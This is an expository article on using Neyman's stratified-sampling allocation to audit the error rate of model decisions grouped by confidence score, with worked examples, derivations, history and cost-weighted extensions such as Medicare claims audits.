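# Neyman allocation of audit effort across model confidence bands

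## What does an audit by confidence band estimate?

Neyman allocation, set out by the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1934, is a survey-sampling rule for dividing a fixed number of observations among the groups in a population. Each group receives observations in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the measured quantity within it, which makes the estimate of the population average as precise as that number of observations allows. Its use on the output of machine-learning models is more recent. Organisations now let models decide cases, such as which industry a new business belongs to, and pay people to check only a sample of the decisions. The model usually gives each decision a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how likely the decision is to be right. An auditor can group decisions with similar scores into bands, which survey statisticians would call strata, and divide the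 reviews among the bands by Neyman's rule.

Such systems commonly use a cutoff, which *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) formalizes as a threshold t. The system accepts every case whose score is at or above t and sends the rest to human review. An accepted case is an automatically resolved case, meaning that the model decided it and no person checked it at the time. If the decision was wrong (an error, in what follows), nobody finds out unless someone checks the case later.

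The US Census Bureau has for years used a system of this kind, the Autocoder, to assign industry codes to new businesses. *Automating Processes for the U.S. Census Business Register* (Kornbau, 2016) reports that the Autocoder coded over 2.8 million of 3.6 million records in 2015. Every three months, experts recode a sample of about 8,000 of the coded records. The Bureau's only information about the error rate comes from these samples, which cover a little over 1% of the automatic decisions in a year.

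The error rate among cases that people already checked is not a valid estimate of the rate above the cutoff, because people checked those cases for their low scores. Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem the selective labels problem. In the version that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) treats, a human decision determines which outcomes are observed, and a model trained on the observed outcomes learns only about those cases.

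### The running example

Suppose a model has automatically resolved 100,000 cases, all with scores of 0.70 or more, and the organisation can review 1,000 of them. The auditor sorts the cases into four bands.

| Band | Confidence score | Cases | Band share W_h | Band error rate p_h | Wrong decisions | Band standard deviation S_h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.995 to 1 | 70,000 | 0.70 | 0.5% | 350 | 0.071 |
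| B | 0.97 to 0.995 | 20,000 | 0.20 | 3% | 600 | 0.171 |
| C | 0.85 to 0.97 | 8,000 | 0.08 | 12% | 960 | 0.325 |
| D | 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 30% | 600 | 0.458 |
| All | 0.70 to 1 | 100,000 | 1.00 | 2.51% | 2,510 | 0.156 |

The auditor can fill in the table's columns up to the band shares by counting cases. The remaining columns contain true values that the auditor does not know, and the purpose of the audit is to estimate the 2.51% in the bottom row. The last column gives the standard deviation within each band, which measures how much the cases in that band differ from one another. If each case counts as 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right, the standard deviation is the square root of p_h(1 − p_h). It is zero in a band where the decisions are all right or all wrong, and it peaks at 0.5 where half of them are wrong.

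The audit aims to estimate the error rate, not to catch as many errors as possible. An auditor who wanted to catch errors would do all 1,000 reviews in band D and find about 300, whereas a sample of 1,000 drawn evenly from all 100,000 cases would find about 25. But reviewing only band D would provide no information about the 1,910 errors in the other three bands.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how American food aid separates measuring the error rate from finding errors to correct. For quality control, each state draws a random sample of households every month, and auditors re-examine those cases in detail and re-interview the participants. The Department of Agriculture uses the results to estimate the state's payment error rate, and from October 2027 a state with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of its benefit costs. Separately,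 many states use risk models to pick the applications most likely to contain a mistake, so staff can correct them before paying benefits. This review can lower the error rate, but the number of errors it finds can't be used to measure that rate.

### What the scores are worth

Scores are calibrated if a fraction c of the decisions scored c are right. For example, nine in ten decisions scored 0.9 should be right. Scores that imply fewer errors than occur are overconfident. In the running example, calibrated scores would put the error rate between 15% and 30% in band D and at 0.5% or less in band A. The true rates are just inside those limits.

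Calibration is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help tell good answers from bad ones. Conversely, a model can rank its decisions by reliability almost correctly while every number it reports is too high.

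There is little reason to assume that a model is well calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the neural networks of their day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade earlier. A language model's confidence score can be the probability it assigns to its own output or a figure it states when asked, and one can be well calibrated while the other is not. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence, found that newer models are not always better calibrated than older ones. An organisation usually cannot look up a model's calibration either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent model releases.

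In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the published study closest to the audit described here, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a probability of being correct with each answer. On a set of 1,000 exam questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, and in the worst case mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 59.6 percentage points. Choi and colleagues could still use such scores for auditing because of how the estimate is calculated.

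### From reviews to an error rate

The simplest audit ignores the bands and draws a simple random sample, in which every case has the same chance of selection. The estimate is the share of reviewed cases that are wrong. With 1,000 reviews, the auditor expects about 25 errors, an estimate of 2.5%. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the same audit, is 0.49 percentage points. The customary 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 1.5% to 3.5%, which is wide for 1,000 reviews.

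About 700 of those reviews land in band A, where they find three or four errors, while band D gets about 20. An auditor may prefer to choose how many reviews each band gets. Arthur Bowley's early work on stratified samples considered only samples that take the same fraction of every stratum. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, considered that restriction unnecessary and allowed arbitrary sample sizes. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, applied the idea to classifiers, using the classifier's own scores to define the strata. They motivate this with an extreme example in which the scores split the cases into groups that the classifier gets entirely right or entirely wrong, so that one review per group would reveal the exact accuracy.

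Once the sampling fractions differ, the auditor can't estimate the overall error rate just by counting errors in the sample. Under equal allocation, with 250 reviews in each band, the expected finds are 1.25 errors in A, 7.5 in B, 30 in C and 75 in D. The total is about 114 errors in 1,000 reviews, or 11.4%, which is more than four times the true rate. This happens even if the reviewers make no mistakes, because band D holds 2% of the cases but makes up 25% of the sample.

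The remedy is to weight each band by its share of the cases. If the n_h reviews in band h turn up x_h errors, then

estimated error rate = sum over bands of W_h × (x_h / n_h)

In the example, each of the 250 reviews in band A represents 280 cases, and each review in band D represents 8. Scaling up the expected number of errors found in each band gives 350, 600, 960 and 600 errors, which are the true numbers in the table. Cochran (1977) points out in *Sampling Techniques* that the unweighted average is safe when the auditor samples the same fraction of every band, because it then equals the weighted average.

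The weighted estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated audits equals the true error rate. A wrong decision in band h enters the sample with probability n_h/N_h, where N_h is the number of cases in the band. If it is sampled, it adds W_h/n_h to the estimate, where W_h is N_h/N and N is the total number of cases. Multiplying the probability by this amount shows that each wrong decision adds 1/N on average, whatever its band. Summed over all wrong decisions, these contributions equal the true error rate.

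The auditor sets the chances of selection and counts the band shares, so that argument uses the confidence scores only to sort the cases into bands. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, call the same estimator the stratified human mean, an apt name because it averages only human verdicts. Choi and colleagues checked the result on GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice benchmark where they knew every correct answer and the model's true accuracy was 80.54%. They hid the answer key, ran 5,000 simulated audits at each of five budgets, and found a bias close to zero under every fixed way of dividing the reviews among the bands.

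The argument requires random selection within each band, a number of reviews fixed beforehand, and at least one review in every band. Nearly everything the audit can conclude about the overall error rate depends on the random selection. Choi and colleagues also calculate what the revealed labels establish on their own, without considering how the auditor chose them. In the running example, the 114 errors found among 1,000 reviewed cases would then be compatible with any error rate from 0.1% to 99.1%, because 99,000 cases remain unseen.

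The last condition rules out treating the most confident band as correct and reviewing only the others. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) tried something similar when estimating dollar totals from machine-read administrative texts. The procedure treated the machine's label as correct wherever a selection rule accepted it, and used human reading to estimate only the remainder. The interval around the total therefore left out any errors in the accepted part. In 3 of 30 trials at the looser setting, the rule accepted every text and the interval had zero width. In the running example, skipping band A would miss 350 errors and lower the expected estimate from 2.51% to 2.16%.

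All this, like the rest of the analysis, assumes that the reviewers are right, which is an idealisation. At the Census Bureau, two experts code each sampled record independently, and Kornbau reports that a third has to settle 20% to 25% of the cases. Choi and colleagues work out what happens when reviewers err, and low error rates are the difficult case. Suppose reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good decisions and miss 5% of bad ones. The audit would then converge on 3.36% instead of 2.51%, because good decisions far outnumber bad ones, and extra reviews would not help. An auditor who knows the reviewers' own error rates, for instance from a set of cases with settled answers, can correct the estimate.

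### How precise the estimate is

A single review in band h yields a 0 or a 1 with variance S_h². The average of n_h independent reviews has variance S_h²/n_h, and weighting it by W_h multiplies that by W_h². Since the auditor draws separately in each band, the variances add:

variance of the estimate = sum over bands of W_h² S_h² / n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance. Because an auditor does not review the same case twice, each review leaves fewer cases to be uncertain about. Each band's term in the variance is therefore multiplied by the finite population correction, 1 − n_h/N_h, which falls to zero when the auditor reviews the whole band. With 250 reviews per band, the correction reduces the variance from band D by an eighth and barely changes the variance from band A. The standard error is 0.42 percentage points with or without the correction.

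Many studies in this field report mean squared error instead of variance. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias, so it equals the variance when the estimate is unbiased.

The quality of the confidence scores affects the precision of the estimate. If the scores were pure noise, every band would have an error rate of about 2.51%. The estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error under equal allocation would be 0.72 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for a simple random sample.

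In practice the auditor does not know S_h and has to estimate the variance from the same reviews, which takes at least two per band. When errors are rare, this estimate can be wrong without any warning. About 29% of the time, 250 reviews in band A will find no errors. The usual formula then gives a variance of zero for that band, and the reported interval is too narrow.

That matters because band A accounts for 56% of the estimate's variance under equal allocation, even though the model is almost always right there. Band D, with its 30% error rate, accounts for 2%. One more or one fewer error among the 250 reviews in band A changes the estimate by 0.28 percentage points, compared with 0.008 in band D.

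## Why does the best allocation follow band size times standard deviation?

Under equal allocation, band A contributes far more of the estimate's variance than band D, so the auditor can reduce the total variance by moving reviews from D to A. Moving one review lowers A's contribution by about 29 times as much as it raises D's. A second move reduces the variance slightly less, because A now has more reviews and D fewer. The auditor reaches Neyman allocation when no further move among the four bands would reduce the variance.

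### Deriving the rule

Band h contributes W_h² S_h² / n_h to the variance of the estimate. One more review in the band lowers this contribution by W_h² S_h² / (n_h(n_h + 1)), or about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If this figure differed between two bands, moving a review to the band with the larger figure would lower the total variance. The best allocation therefore makes this figure equal in every band.

Calculus makes the argument exact. The auditor wants the smallest variance among all allocations whose n_h add up to n. A standard tool for finding a minimum under a constraint is the Lagrange multiplier, an extra unknown λ that multiplies the constraint:

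L = sum over bands of W_h² S_h² / n_h + λ × (sum over bands of n_h − n)

Setting the derivative of L with respect to n_h to zero gives −W_h² S_h² / n_h² + λ = 0, and hence

n_h = W_h S_h / √λ

Since λ is the same for every band, n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. The n_h must also add up to n, so √λ equals the sum of the W_h S_h divided by n. The result is

n_h = n × W_h S_h / (sum over all bands of W_h S_h)

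Substituting these numbers into the variance formula gives the smallest variance that n reviews can achieve:

minimum variance = (sum over bands of W_h S_h)² / n

The zero derivative marks a minimum rather than a maximum because each band's contribution to the variance falls more and more slowly as its reviews increase. Cochran uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality instead of calculus. It implies that the variance times n is at least (sum of W_h S_h)², with equality only when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, prefers the Lagrange multiplier because it also works for other measures of error and other cost structures.

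The finite population correction does not change the rule, because it subtracts the same amount, the sum of W_h S_h² / N, from the variance for every allocation. The derivation assumes that the auditor knows each S_h and that every review takes the same effort, and in practice neither may be true.

### Neyman and Tschuprow

Neyman proved the result in yet another way. He split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the sample is divided. In the notation used here, an allocation's variance exceeds the minimum by

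sum over bands of n_h × (W_h S_h / n_h − (sum of W_h S_h) / n)²

Squares cannot be negative, so the auditor does best by making every square zero, which happens when n_h is proportional to W_h S_h.

Neyman's example was a survey of the Polish working class by the Institute for Social Problems in Warsaw. The survey sampled whole districts, some of which had many workers and others almost none. Neyman thought it unreasonable to sample the same percentage of districts from a stratum where 60% of the people were workers as from one where 5% were. But he hesitated to leave out the second stratum, because it might contain as many workers in total and their family conditions might be very different. The same reasoning applies to band A, which has the lowest error rate of the four bands but contains 350 wrong decisions.

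The Russian statistician Alexander Tschuprow published the allocation formula in 1923, eleven years before Neyman. He derived it from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Chuprov, Aleksander Aleksandrovich*. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, found no reference to Tschuprow where Neyman presents the formula, and their "kind interpretation" is that this was an oversight. The omission was awkward because Major Greenwood and Leon Isserlis had publicly accused Neyman in 1927 of ignoring Tschuprow's work on a different set of formulas. Isserlis took part in the discussion of Neyman's 1934 paper but did not notice the new omission. Neyman acknowledged Tschuprow's priority in 1952.

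Fienberg and Tanur think Neyman's version had more influence because it gave survey-takers a procedure they could follow, while Tschuprow's papers were abstract and far from any application. Kadane lists other derivations by Gram in 1883 and Kowalsky in 1924.

### The rule applied to the four bands

In the running example, the products W_h S_h add up to 0.1187. Dividing each band's product by that sum and multiplying by 1,000 gives the number of reviews for that band.

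| Band | W_h × S_h | Reviews | Share of the band's cases | Expected errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0494 | 416 | 0.6% | 2.1 |
| B | 0.0341 | 288 | 1.4% | 8.6 |
| C | 0.0260 | 219 | 2.7% | 26.3 |
| D | 0.0092 | 77 | 3.9% | 23.1 |
| All | 0.1187 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 60.1 |

Under the formula, the share of a band's cases that the auditor reviews depends only on S_h, but the number of reviews also depends on W_h. A case in band D is therefore about 6.5 times as likely to be reviewed as a case in band A, but band A still gets more than five times as many reviews because it has 35 times as many cases.

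Under Neyman allocation, each band's share of the variance equals its share of the reviews. Band A gets 42% of the reviews and contributes 42% of the variance, down from 56% under equal allocation.

The next table compares four ways of spending 1,000 reviews. The last column shows how many reviews each would need to match Neyman allocation's precision. The figures omit the finite population correction, which would lower the standard error under Neyman allocation from 0.375 to 0.372 percentage points.

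| Design | Reviews in A, B, C, D | Standard error (percentage points) | Reviews needed to reach 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 700, 200, 80, 20 | 0.495 | 1,738 |
| Proportional allocation | 700, 200, 80, 20 | 0.469 | 1,559 |
| Equal allocation | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0.418 | 1,239 |
| Neyman allocation | 416, 288, 219, 77 | 0.375 | 1,000 |

Neyman allocation gives a standard error about a quarter lower than that of a simple random sample of the same size. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of reviews, so a simple random sample would need 74% more reviews to match it.

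In the example, equal allocation does better than proportional allocation, even though it ignores the bands' sizes and error rates. Equal allocation would be optimal if W_h S_h were the same in every band. W_h S_h is 5.4 times as large in A as in D, whereas W_h is 35 times as large, so equal allocation is closer to the optimum than proportional allocation.

In one of Cochran's examples, equal allocation is almost exactly right. He estimates the total population of 64 American cities from a sample of 24, with the 16 largest cities in one stratum and the other 48 in another. The standard error is 2,365 thousand inhabitants for a simple random sample, 1,372 thousand for proportional allocation and 1,044 thousand for 12 cities from each stratum. Neyman's formula allocates 12.2 cities to the first stratum and 11.8 to the second, because the large cities vary enough more in population to offset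 their smaller number. This near-equality is a coincidence and should not be expected in general. Choi and colleagues found equal allocation clearly worse than proportional allocation for GPT-5.5's answers, most of which fell into a few large bands.

### Why not review the least confident cases?

The standard deviation S_h in the rule, which is easy to mistake for the band's error rate p, equals √(p(1 − p)). If wrong decisions count as 1 and right ones as 0, the band's average is p. A wrong decision lies 1 − p from that average and a right one lies p from it, so the average squared distance, S_h², is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

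Reviews vary most in a band where half the decisions are wrong, so the auditor needs the most reviews there to estimate the average precisely. A band with a 70% error rate has the same standard deviation as one with 30%. At a 90% error rate, the standard deviation is 0.30, slightly below the 0.325 of band C, which has a 12% error rate. A band with a 90% error rate would therefore get fewer reviews than band C if the two were the same size.

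Automatically resolved cases rarely have error rates above one half, so in practice the bands with lower confidence have larger standard deviations. But the standard deviations differ much less than the error rates, because S_h is roughly the square root of p when p is small. The error rate in D is 60 times the rate in A, while the standard deviation is only 6.5 times as large.

Assigning more reviews to bands where the model is less confident can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the scores. An audit of 100 cases in band A, 200 in B, 300 in C and 400 in D should find about 160 errors, compared with 60 under Neyman allocation. But its standard error is 0.571 percentage points, compared with 0.495 for a simple random sample that ignores the scores. Three quarters of the variance comes from band A, which gets only 100 reviews. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger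 variance than proportional allocation, as happens here.

Reviewing the least confident cases makes more sense for other purposes. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil et al., 2024) contrasts sampling for evaluation with active learning, in which developers label the cases that should most improve the model when they retrain it. Sampling for evaluation instead favours data on which the model's performance is most uncertain. When estimating an error rate over all cases, a band's size matters as well as that uncertainty.

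### When proportional allocation is nearly as good

An auditor who uses proportional allocation needs no estimate of S_h, so it helps to know how much precision this simplicity costs. The answer is

variance under proportional allocation − variance under Neyman allocation = sum over bands of W_h (S_h − mean S)² / n

Here mean S is the sum of the W_h S_h, which is the average of the band standard deviations weighted by band share. The formula measures how much the standard deviations differ between bands. In the running example, mean S is 0.119 and the S_h range from 0.071 to 0.458. Neyman allocation has 36% less variance than proportional allocation, and bands C and D account for almost three quarters of that difference, though they hold only a tenth of the cases.

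The gain from proportional allocation over a simple random sample has a similar formula, the sum of W_h (p_h − p)² / n, where p is the overall error rate, so it depends on how much the error rates differ between bands. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (2008) notes that proportional allocation is at least as precise as a simple random sample if the auditor draws with replacement. Auditors normally draw without replacement, and proportional allocation can then be very slightly less precise if the bands have almost identical error rates.

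The two formulas together account for the whole difference between the top and bottom rows of the second table. Fixing the number of reviews in each band in proportion to its size removes 10% of the simple random sample's variance. Shifting reviews towards the bands with larger standard deviations removes another 32%, leaving the minimum of 58%.

In this example, most of the gain comes from the allocation. Textbooks tend to suggest otherwise. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from an online text on survey sampling, describes the gain over proportional allocation as fairly small and says practitioners often prefer proportional allocation for that reason.

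How much Neyman allocation improves on proportional allocation depends on where the error rates lie. Between error rates of 30% and 70%, the standard deviation stays between 0.458 and 0.5, so the two allocations are almost the same when error rates fall in that range. For example, with four bands of equal size and error rates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, Neyman allocation lowers the variance by only 0.7%, even though the scores separate the cases fairly well. When most decisions are right and the error rates range from 0.5% to 30%, as in the running example, the standard deviations differ several-fold, so Neyman allocation can help more. Both situations occur in real data, and Fogliato and colleagues found that Neyman allocation improved on proportional allocation only sometimes.

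Proportional allocation also gives the tightest bound from Hoeffding's inequality, as Choi and colleagues show. The inequality limits the probability that an estimate misses the truth by more than a given margin, and it requires no knowledge of the error rates in the bands. With 1,000 reviews in the running example, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within 4.3 percentage points of the truth under proportional allocation, and within 5.0 points under Neyman allocation. Both margins are too wide to be much use for an error rate of 2.51%, but the tighter bound makes proportional allocation a sensible default. If the auditor knows nothing about the S_h and treats them as equal, Neyman's formula reduces to proportional allocation. Neyman recommended proportional allocation for surveys where nobody knew at the time of sampling which quantities researchers would later study.

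### Whole numbers

Neyman's formula almost never gives whole numbers. For the running example it gives 416.1, 287.5, 219.1 and 77.2, and rounding each to the nearest whole number produces the best whole-number allocation. Rounding is more likely to miss the best allocation when the sample is small. Wright (2014), in *A Simple Method of Exact Optimal Sample Allocation under Stratification*, gives an example with three strata and a sample of 10, where the formula yields 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64. A common method rounds each number down, then adds the two remaining units to the strata with the largest fractions. The result is 5, 4 and 1, with a variance 2.5% above that of the best allocation, 4, 4 and 2.

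Wright's exact method assigns only whole numbers of reviews. The auditor starts with one review in every band, then assigns the rest one at a time, each to the band where it lowers the variance most. Raising a band's count from m − 1 to m lowers the variance by exactly W_h² S_h² / ((m − 1)m), so each step only requires comparing one number per band. Choosing the largest gain at each step always produces the best overall allocation, because the gains within a band shrink with every review, so the auditor never has to accept a smaller gain to reach a larger one later. Wright also noticed that the US House of Representatives uses the same procedure to divide its seats among the states. The R package *allocation* (Raim, 2025) implements the method.

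For an audit of 1,000 cases, the exact method is mostly a convenience because, as Kadane points out, the variance changes little near the optimum. In the running example, an auditor who simply reviews 400, 300, 200 and 100 cases gets a standard error of 0.377 percentage points instead of 0.375.

The step-by-step version has a more practical use when the auditor doesn't know how many reviews the budget will pay for. Kadane faced this problem in an audit of a government database. Nobody knew how long it would take to find the paper records behind each sampled item, and the cost estimates could have been wrong by a factor of two. Kadane ordered the reviews by their benefit, so that whenever the work stopped, the completed reviews would be the best allocation for their cost. If the audit in the running example ended after 600 reviews, it would have covered 250 cases in A, 173 in B, 131 in C and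 46 in D, which is the best division of 600. The decision to stop must not depend on what the reviewers have found.

Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, adds reviews in the same order until the variance is low enough to meet a target precision. The formula for the minimum variance gives a quick estimate of how many reviews are needed. For a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, the running example needs about 2,250.

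### Full bands and minimum counts

The formula can also assign a band more reviews than it has cases. With a budget of 30,000 reviews in the running example, band D's quota would be 2,317, but the band has only 2,000 cases. The auditor then reviews all of band D, which therefore contributes no variance, and divides the remaining 28,000 reviews among A, B and C by the same formula, giving them 12,627, 8,725 and 6,648. If one of these quotas had exceeded the number of cases in its band, the auditor would have repeated the step. *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation* (2021) shows that this repeated calculation gives the minimum variance. In Wright's method, the auditor stops assigning reviews to a band once all its cases are included.

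A variance estimate requires at least two reviews per band. Wright's method can guarantee this by starting with two reviews in each band instead of one. In the running example, this minimum matters only for very small audits, because band D's quota falls below two when the total is 25 or less.

A higher minimum makes sense when the auditor works in rounds and estimates the S_h from the reviews so far. Hahn, Schneeweiss and Wang (2025) studied such a procedure in *Adaptive multi-wave sampling for efficient chart validation*, with reviewers reading patients' medical charts to check an algorithm's output. They found that Neyman's formula can cut a stratum's quota to zero, after which nobody samples it again and the estimate may become biased. In their simulations, they therefore took at least 10 charts from each stratum in every batch of 100.

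Band A is most exposed to this problem. Its errors are so rare that 100 reviews would find none about 61% of the time, which gives an estimated standard deviation of zero and a quota of zero for the next round. Even the full 416 reviews find only about two errors on average, and they find none about one time in eight. Each error found in those reviews adds 0.17 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

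## How do the costs of errors and reviews change the allocation?

The rule so far treats every error as equally serious and every review as equally quick. But an organisation that pays invoices automatically may care more about how much money its mistakes cost than how many it makes, and a doubtful case may take much longer to review than an obvious one.

When some errors cost more than others, the auditor records a loss for each reviewed case instead of a 0 or a 1. The loss is zero if the decision was right and the cost of the mistake if it was wrong. The weighted estimate then gives the average loss per case, and the variance formula stays the same, except that S_h is now the standard deviation of the loss within band h. Only relative losses affect the allocation, because doubling the cost of every error would double every S_h and leave the best allocation unchanged.

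### Spending minutes instead of reviews

Suppose a review in band h takes c_h minutes and the auditor has C minutes in total. The derivation is the same as before, except that the constraint now applies to minutes:

L = sum over bands of W_h² S_h² / n_h + λ × (sum over bands of c_h n_h − C)

Setting the derivative with respect to n_h to zero gives −W_h² S_h² / n_h² + λc_h = 0, so n_h is proportional to W_h S_h / √c_h. The budget determines λ, and the result is

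n_h = C × (W_h S_h / √c_h) / (sum over all bands of W_h S_h √c_h)

minimum variance = (sum over bands of W_h S_h √c_h)² / C

If all reviews take equally long, this rule reduces to Neyman allocation. The square root keeps the adjustment for time mild. A band whose reviews take four times as long as those of an otherwise identical band gets half as many reviews, so it still uses twice as many minutes. Each band's share of the variance now equals its share of the minutes.

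The same proportions apply if the auditor wants to reach a required precision in the fewest minutes, and the second formula then gives the number of minutes needed. *Design Optimization With Multiple Objectives* (Chromy, 1987) describes this kind of problem as a general one in survey design.

### The example with costs

In the running example, suppose an error costs $200 in band A and $100 in the other bands. A review takes 4 minutes in A and B, 9 in C and 16 in D, and the auditor has 5,000 minutes.

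| Band | Cost of an error | Standard deviation of loss S_h | Minutes per review | Reviews | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $14.1 | 4 | 649 | 2,596 |
| B | $100 | $17.1 | 4 | 224 | 896 |
| C | $100 | $32.5 | 9 | 114 | 1,026 |
| D | $100 | $45.8 | 16 | 30 | 480 |
| All | | | | 1,017 | 4,998 |

The true average loss is $2.86 per case, or $286,000 over all 100,000 cases. The audit estimates this average with a standard error of $0.54 per case.

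Band A gets 64% of the reviews, compared with 42% when all errors and all reviews counted the same. The higher error costs alone would raise its share to 59%, and the unequal review times alone to 47%. Higher error costs shift reviews to band A because each review there represents so many cases, 108 in this design. An error found in band A adds about $21,600 to the estimated total loss, compared with about $6,700 for one found in band D.

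An auditor who kept the proportions from the previous section could complete about 830 reviews in 5,000 minutes, with a standard error of $0.62. Matching the standard error of the best allocation would take 32% more time, mostly because those proportions ignore the costs of errors. An auditor who allowed for these costs but ignored the review times c_h would need only 6% more time, so rough guesses at c_h are good enough.

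### When a few errors are very expensive

Errors within a band rarely all cost the same. If a fraction p_h of the decisions in the band are wrong, then

S_h² = p_h × (average squared loss of an error) − (p_h × average loss of an error)²

When errors are rare, the second term is tiny and the variance depends almost entirely on the average squared loss. Squaring gives large losses far more influence on the variance than they have on the average loss.

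Suppose that 343 of the 350 errors in band A cost $100 each and the other seven cost $5,100 each. The average cost per error is still $200, and the true loss is still $2.86 per case. But the average squared cost per error rises from 40,000 to 530,000, and the seven expensive errors account for 98% of it. The standard deviation in band A rises from $14.1 to $51.5. The best allocation puts 997 reviews in band A and 155 in the other three bands combined. Even with that allocation, the standard error more than doubles, to $1.28.

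The standard error also understates the practical difficulty. About nine audits in ten would find none of the seven expensive errors. On average, those audits would estimate the loss at $2.50 per case, and their samples would contain no sign of the errors they had missed.

The auditor can get a much smaller standard error if the amount at stake in each case is known beforehand, as it is for an invoice. Suppose band A contains 1,400 cases with $5,100 at stake and 68,600 with $100, and the model gets 0.5% of each group wrong. If the auditor treats the groups as separate bands, the first gets 331 reviews and the second gets 318, and the standard error returns to $0.54. Every error within a group costs the same, so the $5,100 cases no longer inflate the standard deviation for the $100 cases.

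### Medical-claims audits

Auditors of American medical claims have worked on this problem for decades. They know what the insurer paid on every claim, but they learn how much of it was unjustified only by examining the records. Their usual starting point is the all-or-nothing model, in which the whole payment X is disallowed with probability P and the whole payment is allowed otherwise, whatever its size. The variance of the disallowed amount is then

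P × (variance of X) + P(1 − P) × (average of X)²

This is the earlier formula for S_h² in another form. Because the chance of an error does not depend on the amount, the auditor can take the averages over all payments, which are on file, and lacks only the error rate.

The second term is easy to overlook. Edwards, Liu and Delage (2023), in *Model-based stratification of payment populations in Medicare integrity investigations*, give the example of 249 payments for power wheelchairs, most of them close to $4,000. The payments vary little, but if half of them are errors, the disallowed amounts are a mix of zeros and sums near $4,000, and their variance is more than 800 times that of the payments. The common practice of planning a sample from the variance of the payments therefore works only when nearly all of them are errors.

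Edwards and colleagues tested the model on 166 samples from investigations of providers suspected of overbilling Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Of the 7,588 payments, 69% were wholly or almost wholly disallowed, 24% were wholly or almost wholly allowed, and 7.5% fell in between. Larger payments were no more likely to be wrong. The model fits these data well, but three quarters of the samples came from home health providers, and the error rates are this high because investigators already suspected the providers.

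In these investigations, the government demands repayment of a lower confidence bound, an amount the true overpayment should exceed 90% of the time. More precise samples therefore recover more money. Edwards and colleagues proposed grouping payments into strata by size so that the number of payments times their standard deviation is about the same in each stratum, with the standard deviation computed from the all-or-nothing model. Neyman allocation then assigns the same number of reviews to each stratum.

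They compared this design with several older ones on 104 sets of payments, using samples of 30, 60 or 90 and two, three or four strata, for 936 test cases in all. A design passed if its 90% bound held in at least 89% of simulated audits at each of seven error rates from 10% to 100%. The new design, set up for an assumed error rate of 20%, passed in 227 cases, and the standard method of Dalenius and Hodges in 120. Simple random samples passed in all 936 because the researchers had selected sets of payments for which such samples worked. Where the new design and most of the older ones passed, these designs typically recovered 4 to 6 percentage points more of the overpayment than a simple random sample of the same size, and occasionally up to 22 points more.

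Stratification improved precision but often made the confidence bound unreliable. Payments within a stratum are of similar size, so when most of them are errors, the disallowed amounts are many similar sums and a few zeros. A small sample easily misses the zeros and overstates the total. In an audit of automatic decisions, most losses are zero, so a small sample easily misses the few that aren't and understates the total, which makes the upper confidence limit unreliable.

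Norris (2018), in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, works with the same model for California's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. A pilot would force the provider to pull its records twice, so Norris looks for a sample size that needs no pilot. If nobody can estimate the error rate, the auditor can plan for the rate that makes the variance largest, which is

average squared claim / (2 × squared average claim)

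or 100% if the formula gives more than that. For equal claims this is 50%, as with right-or-wrong outcomes. Norris simulated two sets of claims modelled on published ones. The worst rate was 67% for 9,000 home-health claims of fairly similar size and 100% for 4,033 more unequal items. The resulting sample size is also large enough if some claims are only partly wrong, provided the wrong part is always the same fraction of the claim.

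Such caution is excessive when errors are rare, since with equal losses and an error rate of 2.51%, planning for 50% would call for about ten times as many reviews as necessary. Norris also favours a different estimator, which multiplies the disallowed share of the sampled dollars by the total claimed. It does better at most error rates, but under the all-or-nothing model it can remove at most a fraction P of the variance, which is negligible when P is 2.51%.

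The use of known amounts in computing S_h carries over best to automatic decisions. The assumption that errors are unrelated to amounts is more doubtful for these decisions, because a model could well make more mistakes on unusual and expensive cases. But the auditor needs the assumption to hold only within each band, and can check it against past reviews.

### A usable estimate for every band

An organisation may also want to know the error rate in each band, for instance to decide whether the model should keep resolving cases in band D. Neyman allocation is poorly suited to this. With right-or-wrong outcomes and 1,000 reviews, band D gets only 77, and the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 20% to 40%.

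Equal allocation serves band D much better, at the expense of the overall rate. Several compromises lie in between. One gives out half the reviews equally and the other half by Neyman's rule. Costa, Satorra and Ventura proposed a similar mixture of equal and proportional allocation in 2004. The power allocation that Bankier published in 1988 sets

n_h proportional to (S_h / p_h) × X_h^q

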